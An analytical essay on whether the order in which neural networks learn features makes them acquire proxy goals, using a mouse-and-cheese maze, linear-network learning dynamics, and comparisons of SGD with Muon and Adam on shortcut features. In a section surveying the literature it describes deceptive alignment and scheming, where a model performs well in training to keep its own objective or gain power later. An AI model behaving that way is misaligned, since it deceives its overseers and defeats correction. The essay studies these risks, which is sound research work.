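# From the order of feature learning to the acquisition of proxy goals: the argument and its gaps

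## The argument in five steps

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, in situations unlike those it was trained in. Researchers have produced it in small game-playing agents, and several writers on AI safety expect it in far more capable systems. One explanation is based on the order in which neural networks learn. Networks often learn simple or strongly signalled structure in their data before anything subtler, so on this explanation, a network trained to pursue a goal will first learn an easy stand-in for that goal.

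### Training, reward and a maze with cheese in it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each update, the training program measures the network's error and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it. These slopes together make up the gradient. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves each weight a short way in the direction that reduces the error. The process is local, meaning that it improves the current network without comparing it with very different ones.

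Either labelled examples or rewards can drive the updates. With labelled examples, each input comes with its correct answer, so the error shows which output would have been right. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, and the designers supply only a reward, a number that scores what happened. Policy gradient methods then make the sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. An action the network never tries gets no credit, and the network's own behaviour determines which situations it learns from.

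A feature is a function of the input that gives a number, such as one that indicates whether a red object is present. Its predictivity is how often it agrees with the correct answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a given network can extract and use it. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does.

The running example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse searches a maze for cheese, and in most of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal, which is what the designers want the mouse to do, is to go to the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A maze in which the two goals require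 different behaviour, such as one with the cheese near the bottom, is a distinguishing level.

Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and reaching it earns one point. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns at least 0.99 points per maze on average, while a mouse that always finds the cheese earns 1. A policy's regret is the gap between what it earns and the most it could earn, so the first mouse's regret is at most 0.01.

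Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. They scaled rewards so that a policy's total lies between 0 and 1, and modelled realistic training as a search that may stop at any policy within some margin ε of the best training reward. If distinguishing levels make up a share of training no larger than ε, at least one policy within the margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly and does badly on the intended goal once distinguishing levels become common. They note that they do not model the inductive biases of training, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, so the theorem does not show whether real training would produce the corner policy or the cheese policy. The argument from learning order is meant to settle that.

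### The steps

1. **Training learns simple, available structure first.** When several features would each reduce a network's error, the network picks up the easily extracted or strongly signalled ones before the others.
2. **Networks acquire goals as they acquire features.** Coming to pursue the corner is the same sort of event as coming to detect a red object, and the same regularities govern both.
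3. **The order holds when the signal is reward.** Researchers mostly established the regularities with labelled examples, and this step carries them over to reinforcement learning.
4. **Proxy goals are usually simpler or more available than intended ones.** The corner is always in the same place, while the cheese is something the mouse has to find.
5. **What a network acquires first stays.** Later training adds to the early goal or works around it, and does not replace it.

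Steps 1 and 2 imply that simple goals are learned before complicated ones. Step 3 extends this to agents that learn from reward, and step 4 identifies the simple goal as the proxy. The conclusion, the order claim, is that the policy acquires the proxy goal earlier in training than the intended goal. In the maze, the mouse learns to head for the corner before it learns to head for the cheese.

The stronger persistence claim is that the proxy goal is still in place when training ends. Steps 1 to 4 do not establish this, because they concern only what is learned first, and something learned later can replace it. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed such a sequence in a cheese maze, where a policy learned first to move up and left, then to head for the corner region, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

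The support step 5 needs depends on how many of the training mazes are distinguishing levels. If none are, the corner policy already earns full reward, so the reward supplies no gradient against it and the proxy stays by default. If one maze in a hundred is a distinguishing level, the corner policy loses reward there, and updates can push it towards the cheese. The proxy then survives only if something limits the effect of those updates. Distinguishing levels may be too rare for their updates to add up before training ends. Or a mouse that always runs to the corner may rarely reach cheese that is elsewhere, in which case a policy gradient has almost no rewarded action to reinforce. Neither mechanism follows from the corner having been learned first, so a defence of step 5 has to show that one of them, or something like them, operates.

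### Stopping early, converging, training further

If training stops early, the order claim is enough for the argument. Developers who stop after the mouse has acquired the corner goal but before it has acquired the cheese goal will deploy a corner-seeking mouse, whether or not the corner goal would have survived further training. This is a realistic mistake, because a policy that earns 0.99 out of 1 looks finished.

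If developers train a system to convergence (until the reward stops improving), we can't predict its final goal from the order claim alone. Expecting a proxy goal also requires either step 5 or training that contains no distinguishing levels.

The persistence claim matters most in the third case, where a system is later trained for something else. Developers train current frontier models in several stages, typically first on large amounts of raw data, then on examples of good answers, then on reward. If early goals persist, a goal from one stage can shape behaviour after the next.

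Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in 8×8 mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some in a single stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Across 108 agents, features of the first target still attracted the agents somewhat after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the new target's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Swapping the order of the stages could substantially change an agent's final preferences.

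This supports step 5, though only in an easy case. The early goal persisted, but the second-stage mazes in these runs held only one object, so none of them penalised a leftover attraction to the first target. The experimenters had also rewarded that goal on purpose, whereas step 5 concerns proxies that arise without anyone intending them.

### Who has stated the inference, and how firmly

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) states the order claim explicitly but cautiously. It calls a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is proxy aligned if its objective is a stand-in for the training objective, and robustly aligned if the two objectives also match outside training. The argument starts from dependencies between a network's components, not from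 simple features. Gradient descent adjusts each part of a network given the state of the other parts, so a component that helps only in combination with others cannot develop until those others exist. Pursuing a proxy requires a model of how actions affect the proxy. Pursuing the true objective also requires a model of how the proxy bears on that objective. The proxy-aligned system has fewer dependencies, so it should develop first.

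In the maze, being able to locate the cheese helps the mouse little until it can steer to a chosen spot, while a mouse that can steer already benefits from a fixed preference for the corner. The authors call the argument informal. They write that mesa-optimizers "might tend to start" out proxy aligned and would then "possibly" become more robustly aligned, so the argument concerns which comes first and leaves open whether proxy alignment persists.

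They do offer a separate route to persistence. A system with an objective that extends beyond the current round of training might come to understand the training objective and work out that poor scores lead to changes in its weights. It would then have a reason to perform well while keeping its own objective. They call this deceptive alignment, and a mouse that likes corners lacks much of what it requires.

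Eliezer Yudkowsky is much firmer in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that the first solutions an optimisation process finds "are not inner-aligned solutions", meaning that they fit the training objective outwardly but do not pursue it internally, though he hedges this general claim with "it seems to me". His evidence is human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced creatures who mostly pursue other things. He calls it the only case we know about. He moves from what the search finds first to what training produces without arguing separately that the first solutions last. That step is sound if training stops at the first adequate solution, so his argument is about systems stopped early.

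*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defends step 4 without taking a position on the order of learning. It expects learned proxies to "tend to be easier to learn" than the intended objective, for two reasons. A proxy may use features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favour. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often. For example, an agent that needs keys to open chests may come across keys more often than it opens chests.

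The second reason has no obvious counterpart in the results on labelled examples, where every input carries its answer. Density could make a proxy easy to learn even if its features were no simpler than those of the intended goal, in which case step 1 would not explain why the proxy was easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization, which they call "by no means sufficient". Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must track the intended objective in training but not afterwards. They leave the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn for future work.

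Hubinger and colleagues add that pursuing proxies can take less computation than pursuing the true goal. People care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out how each of these helps, down to the way a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. If training also penalises slow computation, they suggest, it might favour a system that pursues proxies even when one that pursues the training objective itself would perform better without the penalty. This goes beyond the claim about order, since on this account the model ends training with the proxy because it takes less computation, whether or not the model learned it first.

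*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives reasons to expect either goal in the maze. It says that the optimiser selects for inductive biases that favour simple goals, which supports the corner as the learned goal. But its "key heuristic" is that, all else equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and that goal is the cheese once training includes any levels that distinguish the two. The paper begins with a warning about reasoning over phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised.

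The most direct discussion of step 5 is Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which contrasts high and low path dependence in training. If path dependence is high, different runs can produce very different models depending on the route each one took. If it is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. His example of low path dependence is grokking, in which a network learning an arithmetic task spends a long time on what he describes as "random stuff" and then settles on the exact algorithm. Step 5 requires something like high path dependence. Hubinger leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

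The degree of path dependence does not by itself determine whether a proxy becomes the final goal. Even under high path dependence, according to a written summary of the talk, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a well-aligned model most likely arises when gradient descent revises an early proxy goal until it is essentially the training objective. On that path, the order claim holds but the persistence claim fails. Under low path dependence, a proxy could still be the final goal because it is the simplest one that fits the training data, and learning it early would not have affected the outcome. Finding a proxy goal in a finished system is therefore weak evidence for the argument from learning order.

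In a later post, *Sticky goals*, Hubinger begins his path-dependent story with a model that "learns some set of proxy goals". He takes the order claim as a premise and proposes an experiment to shed light on the path-dependent case. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a related worry, that a misaligned and ambitious goal might emerge naturally in training and lead a model to perform well in order to gain power later. He finds the arguments for this worry "fairly worrying" when he takes them together. He also allows that gradient descent might never produce such a goal, because it works in small increments, or that a model that doesn't scheme might be easier to reach from wherever training happens to be. He does not "feel confident" that either point removes the concern.

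## How gradient descent learns some features before others

Step 1 of the argument holds that training picks up simple, available structure first. Researchers have worked out the order of learning exactly for linear networks, but for the networks people use in practice they have a mixture of narrower proofs and experiments. The linear case shows most clearly what sets the order, because every quantity in it has a formula.

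### A network with an exact solution

A linear network only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. The product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so a two-layer linear network can compute only what a one-layer network could, but it learns differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives formulas for how such a network changes during training.

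The training data affect these formulas through the covariance between inputs and correct outputs, a table of how strongly each input number varies with each output number. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits this table into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs one combination of input numbers with one combination of output numbers, and its singular value, s, measures how strongly the two vary together. If the inputs identify organisms and the outputs list their attributes, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate dogs from cats.

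The network learns each pattern independently of the others if we make the simplifying assumptions that the input numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the weights start out very small and already line up with the patterns, and the updates are small enough to treat training as continuous. Each pattern then has one relevant weight in each layer, u in the first and v in the second. Their product, a = uv, is how strongly the network has learned the pattern so far. The pattern contributes ½(s − a)² to the error, so learning is complete when a equals s.

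Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how fast the error falls as that weight grows. If τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises, the two weights obey

τ du/dt = v(s − a)

τ dv/dt = u(s − a)

The rule for differentiating a product then gives τ da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, because each obeys the same equation as the other. In that case u² + v² is just 2a, and

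τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the part of the pattern still to learn. On its own it would produce a fast start that gradually tails off. The factor a changes the start completely, because it makes learning slow whenever the network has learned almost none of the pattern. Strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a sudden rise and a levelling off. Solving the equation gives the time at which a pattern reaches half its final strength:

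t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Suppose two patterns have singular values of 4 and 1, and both start at strength a₀ = 0.001. The stronger one reaches half its final strength at (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ. The weaker one reaches half its final strength at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ.

| Time | Strength of the pattern with s = 4 | Strength of the pattern with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
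| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 |

A developer who stopped training at 1.5τ would have a network with 98% of the strong pattern and 2% of the weak one.

The plateau also has a geometric explanation. The error can be treated as a landscape, with a height for every setting of the weights. The landscape is flat at the point where u and v are both zero, because changing one weight has no effect while the other is zero. If s is 1, the error there is 0.5. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.49, while moving one weight to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to about 0.51. A flat point with both downhill and uphill directions is called a saddle point. A network with tiny starting weights begins close to one and takes a long time to move away. Once it has learned the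 strongest pattern, it comes close to another saddle point, where the learned strengths of the other patterns are still near zero. Researchers call this succession of plateaus and drops saddle-to-saddle learning.

The stages separate more cleanly when the starting weights are smaller. With a starting strength of one millionth, the strong and weak patterns reach half strength at about 1.90τ and 6.91τ. With a starting strength of 0.1, the times are 0.46τ and 1.10τ, so the strong pattern still comes first but the weak one follows much sooner.

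### What makes a pattern strong

In these formulas, the order in which the network learns patterns depends only on s, not on how simple each pattern is. Both patterns in the example consist of one input combination and one output combination, so neither is simpler than the other. The network's overall function does grow more complex in stages, as the network learns one pattern, then a second, then a third. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes this staged growth as the simplicity bias of gradient descent.

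The order also depends on having two layers. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for a single layer. When all input numbers vary equally, it reduces to a = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every pattern grows without a plateau and reaches half its final strength at the same time, about 0.69τ. When the inputs vary unequally, a single layer learns the directions with the most variation first, regardless of how they relate to the output. With two layers and small starting weights, covariance with the output determines the order instead, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight.

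Vasudeva and colleagues also calculated s for a simple classification problem in which the examples of each class cluster around a centre and the centres lie in unrelated directions. The singular value for a class is μp, where μ is the distance of its centre from zero and p is the class's share of the training examples, so a signal is stronger if it is larger in the input or appears more often.

Strength depends on the two properties of features from the first section, availability and predictivity. Suppose a feature is either +c or −c and the answer is either +1 or −1. If the feature's sign matches the answer in a share q of the examples, and both signs are equally common, the covariance between feature and answer is c(2q − 1). A feature of size 5 that is right 90% of the time has a covariance of 4, while a feature of size 1 that is always right has a covariance of 1. At the start of training,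 gradient descent therefore pushes a network towards the larger, less reliable feature four times as hard as towards the smaller one.

Step 4 appeals to both simplicity and availability. The linear case supports an order based on availability, but not one based on simplicity of description. "Go to the corner" is shorter to state than "find the cheese wherever it is", but that tells us little about which the mouse will learn first. Someone who expects the mouse to learn the corner first has to show that the signals favouring it are strong in the training data.

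### Nonlinear networks

Practical networks apply a nonlinear activation function between layers, which lets them represent more than a single matrix could. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts deep linear networks among the solvable settings that provide intuition, and compares such settings to the hydrogen atom in physics. It adds that every theory of this kind breaks down outside some range. Saxe and colleagues compared their formulas with a nonlinear network that used the S-shaped tanh function, and cautioned that the comparison depends on the problem.

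Much of the evidence for an order in nonlinear networks is experimental. One well-known example is spectral bias, which Rahaman and colleagues described in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019). If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple added, a network fits the slow wave before the ripple. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) reported a different order, called distributional simplicity bias, in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*. Image classifiers first separate the classes by their average image. They then begin to use covariances, which record how pairs of pixels vary together, and later use higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels.

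Something similar seems to happen in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Rende and colleagues (2024) found that transformers learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many, as summarized in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026). These are different senses of "simple", so a feature that is simpler than another in one sense may not be simpler in another sense.

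Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the order in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, which analyses two-layer nonlinear networks that start from very small weights. At first every hidden unit is dormant, meaning it contributes almost nothing to the output. A dormant unit turns slowly towards the input direction that best matches the network's remaining error, and the better the match, the faster its weights grow. The error hardly changes during this phase. When the first unit grows large enough to become active, the error drops sharply while the active units adjust to one another. The remaining dormant units then turn towards the directions that best match the new, smaller error, and the cycle repeats.

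Kunin and colleagues proved that this procedure matches continuous gradient descent exactly for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, as the starting weights shrink to zero. Its predictions agree with experiments on other two-layer networks, but there is no general proof yet. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) proposed a broader framework that explains saddle-to-saddle learning in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks.

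In one application, Kunin and colleagues found another case where strength, rather than simplicity, determines which features a network learns first. They studied networks that learn modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. These networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies and learn the waves in decreasing order of coefficient size. A fast wave with a large coefficient is learned before a slow wave with a small one, although spectral bias might suggest the opposite order.

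Theorems now cover the first plateau in deeper nonlinear networks. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved that, for networks with smooth activation functions and a single output number, the length of this plateau is inversely proportional to Γ, the overall size of the covariance between the input and the target. The length also depends on how many layers start with very small weights. If those layers start at a scale of 0.01, they lengthen the plateau by a factor of about 4.6 when there are two of them, 100 when there are three and 10,000 when there are four, up to constants that do not depend on the scale.

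Their analysis also shows that when the target combines several nonlinear features and the network has a single output, the network leaves the first plateau by learning all the features together, in proportions set by the data. A network with tiny weights behaves almost like a linear one, and a covariance table with a single output has only one row and so only one pattern. In the earlier example with covariances of 4 and 1, a linear network with one output would grow its weights on both features from the start, in a ratio of 4 to 1. The result covers only the escape from the first plateau, so a network could still learn further features in stages afterwards. But even under gradient descent, learning "the strong feature first" can mean learning mostly the strong feature, with some of the weak one from the beginning.

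### Muon and the reversed order

All these results assume gradient descent or a close variant. Developers do not yet know how to train at large scale with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples, because training becomes unstable. The default is Adam, which rescales the update of each weight. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the update of a whole weight matrix at once and has spread quickly because it trains networks faster.

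A Muon update has four steps:

1. It combines the current gradient of the weight matrix with a decaying sum of earlier ones. This running sum is called momentum.
2. It splits the result into patterns, each with a size, in the same way that the singular value decomposition splits the covariance table.
3. It sets every non-zero size to 1 and leaves the directions alone. The exact decomposition would be too slow to compute at every step, so in practice Muon uses a fast approximation.
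4. It moves the weights by this equalised matrix times the learning rate.

If a gradient contains one pattern of size 4 and another of size 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights 400 times further along the first than the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

Momentum and the approximation make Muon hard to analyse, so theorists study Spectral GD, which keeps the equalising step, uses the exact decomposition and drops the momentum. Vasudeva and colleagues derived its behaviour in linear networks. In a two-layer network, the weights u and v for each pattern grow at a constant rate of 1 until their product, the strength a, reaches the pattern's singular value s. During this growth, each weight equals t at time t and a equals t², so the pattern is complete at time √s, in units set by the learning rate.

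Under Spectral GD, the weak pattern in the earlier example is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 2, whereas under gradient descent the strong pattern was ahead by a factor of about 3.3. At time 1, both patterns under Spectral GD have a strength of 1, which is the weak pattern's full strength but only a quarter of the strong one's. The weak pattern finishes first only because its final strength is lower. It is never the stronger of the two, and the network never learns one pattern without also learning part of the other.

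Spectral GD also removes the plateau, because it scales the gradient up to full size even near the saddle point, where the gradient is tiny. Dragutinović and colleagues observed a drawback of this scaling in simulations. After the network has learned a pattern almost exactly, Spectral GD amplifies the small remaining noise into full-sized steps, so the learned strength oscillates around its target.

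Depth reduces the differences further. With L layers and equally varying inputs, a pattern with singular value s is complete at a time proportional to s^(1/L). For singular values of 4 and 1, the ratio of completion times is 4 with one layer, 2 with two layers and about 1.4 with four. Vasudeva and colleagues also simulated Muon with momentum and found that patterns still grew at similar rates.

In one linear model, gradient descent and Spectral GD end at the same solution. A proof shows that Spectral GD has lower error on rare classes early in training, and that this lead grows steadily until Spectral GD has fitted the rarest class. The lead then closes. So in this setting, the choice of optimiser affects what a network has learned if training stops early, but not if it is trained to convergence.

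Adam, the more widely used of the two optimisers, also complicates step 1. Its updates are hard to analyse, so theorists often study SignGD instead, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that SignGD behaves exactly like Spectral GD on a simplified diagonal linear network, and they conclude that Adam also loses the simplicity bias of gradient descent. This is weaker evidence than the result for Spectral GD because it depends on simplifying both the optimiser and the network.

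A third method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), also makes the times at which features are learned more uniform. SAM shifts the weights in the direction that increases the error most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Gangavarapu and colleagues analysed SAM in a simplified transformer with linear attention, where gradient descent learns one feature per attention head, starting with the most prominent. Using approximate equations for early training, they showed that SAM slows the learning of every feature, but by different amounts, which brings the learning times closer together.

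The researchers then tried to get the same effect with less computation by changing the data. They identified the examples that a small language model learned late and repeated them more often in training. When they fine-tuned several language models, with roughly 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on mathematical reasoning, this improved accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. The gains appeared with both a version of Adam and Muon, which may mean that neither optimiser fully evens out how quickly real language models learn different features. But extra copies of difficult examples could also help for unrelated reasons.

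### Coloured digits, and digits with a bright pixel

If equal learning speeds stop a network from relying on the strongest signal, they should help when that signal is misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In training, each digit appeared in its usual colour 99% of the time. An analysis of the images showed that colour accounted for the strongest patterns and digit shape for weaker ones.

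One experiment compared Muon with two optimisers that also use momentum but do not equalise the patterns. All three soon did well on digits in their usual colours. On digits in unusual colours, Muon improved early in training, while the other two took much longer. Another experiment stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that the digit matched the correct label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Muon was consistently better than SGD on the most difficult combinations, and therefore at classifying the photographs. Adam started behind Muon and eventually drew level.

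Dragutinović and colleagues designed an experiment in which either feature can have the advantage. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added one bright pixel to each training image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so all the 3s had it in one place and all the 7s in another. The digit and the pixel both predicted the answer perfectly, so a network could use either or both. The researchers trained a small image network (two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones) for ten passes through the data.

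One test showed which feature a network relied on by using images whose pixel was in the position for a different digit. Given a picture of a 5 with the pixel for a 4, a network that relies on shape outputs 5 and one that relies on the pixel outputs 4. A second test used ordinary MNIST images with no added pixel.

The two networks were trained on the same data, but the SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer and still relied more on the digit than on the pixel at the end of training. The Muon network began using the pixel earlier, and by the end the pixel influenced its answers more than the digit did. The result held in a run of 100 passes, in which SGD's preference for the digit settled at a stable level. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' last hidden layer could recover both features throughout, so the digit was still represented there when the pixel gained influence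 and the networks used the digit less.

By most standards, one pixel in a fixed position is a simpler feature than the shape of a handwritten digit. SGD nevertheless favoured the digit, which is further evidence that strength matters more than simplicity. Dragutinović and colleagues use the linear theory to argue that the digit is the stronger feature at the pixel's normal brightness, so SGD learns it first, while Muon learns the two together. They couldn't measure strength directly in a nonlinear network, so they assumed a strength curve for each feature, with the shape that the linear theory gives for each optimiser. They then converted the curves into predictions of how much each network would rely on each feature, and the predictions resembled the results. The linear theory is therefore a good qualitative description of the experiment, but the match isn't an independent test of the claim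 that the digit was stronger.

Varying the brightness of the pixel comes closer to such a test. When the pixel was dim, the SGD network got more of the ordinary digits right at its best point in training than the Muon network did, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel became brighter. The theory predicts this, because SGD learns a weak pattern like a dim pixel late and a strong pattern like a bright pixel first, while Muon learns the dim pixel along with everything else. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD with dim pixels, and bright pixels hurt it less than they hurt SGD.

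SGD is more vulnerable to a misleading feature when the feature is strong and less vulnerable when it is weak. The experiment therefore contradicts a common view that SGD's preference for simple features makes it more vulnerable to misleading ones.

### Muon in large models

Dragutinović and colleagues give DeepSeek-V4 and NanoChat as examples of language models trained with Muon. Muon has not displaced Adam, and Vasudeva and colleagues cite recent benchmarks in which well-tuned versions of Adam remain highly competitive for training language models. The clean order that Saxe and colleagues derived for gradient descent does not automatically carry over to either optimiser.

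Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in transformers. For linear attention, Dragutinović and colleagues showed that continuous gradient descent learns one attention head at a time, while the continuous version of Spectral GD learns all the heads at once. They then trained a small two-layer transformer with ordinary attention to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Training included forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 and backward steps of 1 and 3, and they tested the network on a backward step of 2. The network trained with SGD did nearly as well on this unseen step as on the forward step of 2, while networks trained with Muon or Adam did badly. They take this to mean that learning in stages helps a network find one rule that covers all the cases.

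But SGD lost this advantage when they added layer normalisation or the processing layers that language models normally have between attention layers, or when they changed the measure of error to cross-entropy, the usual choice for language models. All their experiments took minutes on a single graphics processor, and they say they have not answered the questions about Muon at larger scale. We can't tell from these results whether a large language model trained with Muon learns its features in a different order from one trained with SGD, partly because nobody can yet train the SGD model for comparison.

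Step 1 is therefore well supported only in the narrower form that gradient descent from small weights tends to learn the strongest signals in the data first. For models trained with Muon, and probably Adam, the theory predicts that strong and weak signals grow together. If goals behave like these signals, as step 2 assumes, such a model would acquire the proxy goal and the intended goal at the same time, and the order claim would fail.

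That would not rule out proxy goals. In the pixel experiment, the Muon network relied heavily on the pixel even though SGD would have favoured the digit. But the pixel was weak, and according to step 4, proxies are usually more available than the intended goal. The coloured digits are a closer comparison for a strong proxy, and there Muon reduced the network's dependence on colour. If step 4 is right, replacing SGD with Muon should usually make a network less likely to rely on the proxy, at least early in training.

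## When the first feature learned is the one the network keeps

Step 5 of the argument is that a network keeps what it learns first. The linear networks of the previous section don't support this, because every pattern in them eventually reaches full strength and the strongest one just reaches it first. Nonlinear networks trained on labelled examples can behave differently, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the early feature ever predicts the wrong label in training.

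Researchers usually call an easy but unreliable feature a shortcut, and the feature the designers care about the core feature. A shortcut that agrees with the label on every training example is like the corner when the cheese is always there, and one that is right 95% of the time is like the corner when one maze in twenty is a distinguishing level.

### What "simple" means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of network training to find simple functions, but researchers measure simplicity in different ways. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier's boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several alternatives. A feature may count as simple if it changes slowly as the input changes (low frequency), if a short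 program can compute it (low Kolmogorov complexity), or if a linear classifier can decode it from the network before training. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier researchers relied on partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define, because there was no general definition of a feature.

Paren expects these measures to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions, but such functions are easy to construct. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits. One feature, the parity, is whether the first 50 bits contain an odd number of ones. Another, the vote, assigns each position a fixed, arbitrary plus or minus sign, adds up the signed bits, and checks whether the total is above zero.

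| Definition of simple | Parity | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Few linear pieces | No: the answer switches each time the count of ones rises by one | Yes: one piece is enough |
| Low frequency | No: flipping any of the 50 bits changes the answer | Yes: flipping one bit rarely changes the answer |
| Short description | Yes: one sentence | No: the description has to include 100 arbitrary signs |
| Easy to decode before training | No: a linear classifier does hardly better than guessing | Yes: a linear classifier gets it right |

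The vote is far easier to learn by gradient-based training than the parity. Paren chose parities for his experiments partly because theorists have proved that they are hard to learn. A short description is therefore the least useful of the four definitions here for predicting what a network will learn first.

### Availability can outweigh predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided the dispute over simplicity by controlling predictivity and availability separately. For each training example, they drew two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The sign of each number matched the label, +1 or −1, at the rate they had set as that feature's predictivity. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then added the two vectors to form the input.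 More amplification made a feature more available. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by first passing it through random nonlinear layers.

Some reliance on a shortcut is reasonable, since the shortcut carries information about the label. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance, so a bias of zero means the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the shortcut's predictivity justifies.

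The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias than shallow ones. Networks with nonlinear activation functions had more than otherwise identical linear networks, which came close to the optimal classifier.

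The result also held for images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on pictures that each contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller shape's. The researchers also used more natural photographs of birds, in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds shown against a background associated with the wrong label fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy on those images rose again when they made the birds larger, removed patches of the background or took away its colour.

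They also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically, using several approximations. In a linear network, availability had no effect on which feature the network relied on more. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, relied more on the feature with the larger product of amplification and a number that rises with predictivity. This product closely resembles the covariance that set the order of learning in the previous section. So the same kind of strength seems to determine both which feature a linear network learns early and which one a nonlinear network still prefers at the end of training.

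The experiments did not track the order of learning, so they show which feature a trained network overuses but not whether it learned that feature first. Hermann and colleagues do cite earlier work that links the two more closely. When two image features were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that had been easier to decode with a linear classifier before training.

### How one feature starves another

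In the linear networks of the previous section, each pattern had its own error to reduce, so learning one did not interfere with learning the others. But two features that predict the same label share an error. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how a network that learns one such feature faster than the other soon correctly classifies the examples that contain the faster one. Those examples then supply very little gradient for learning the slower feature.

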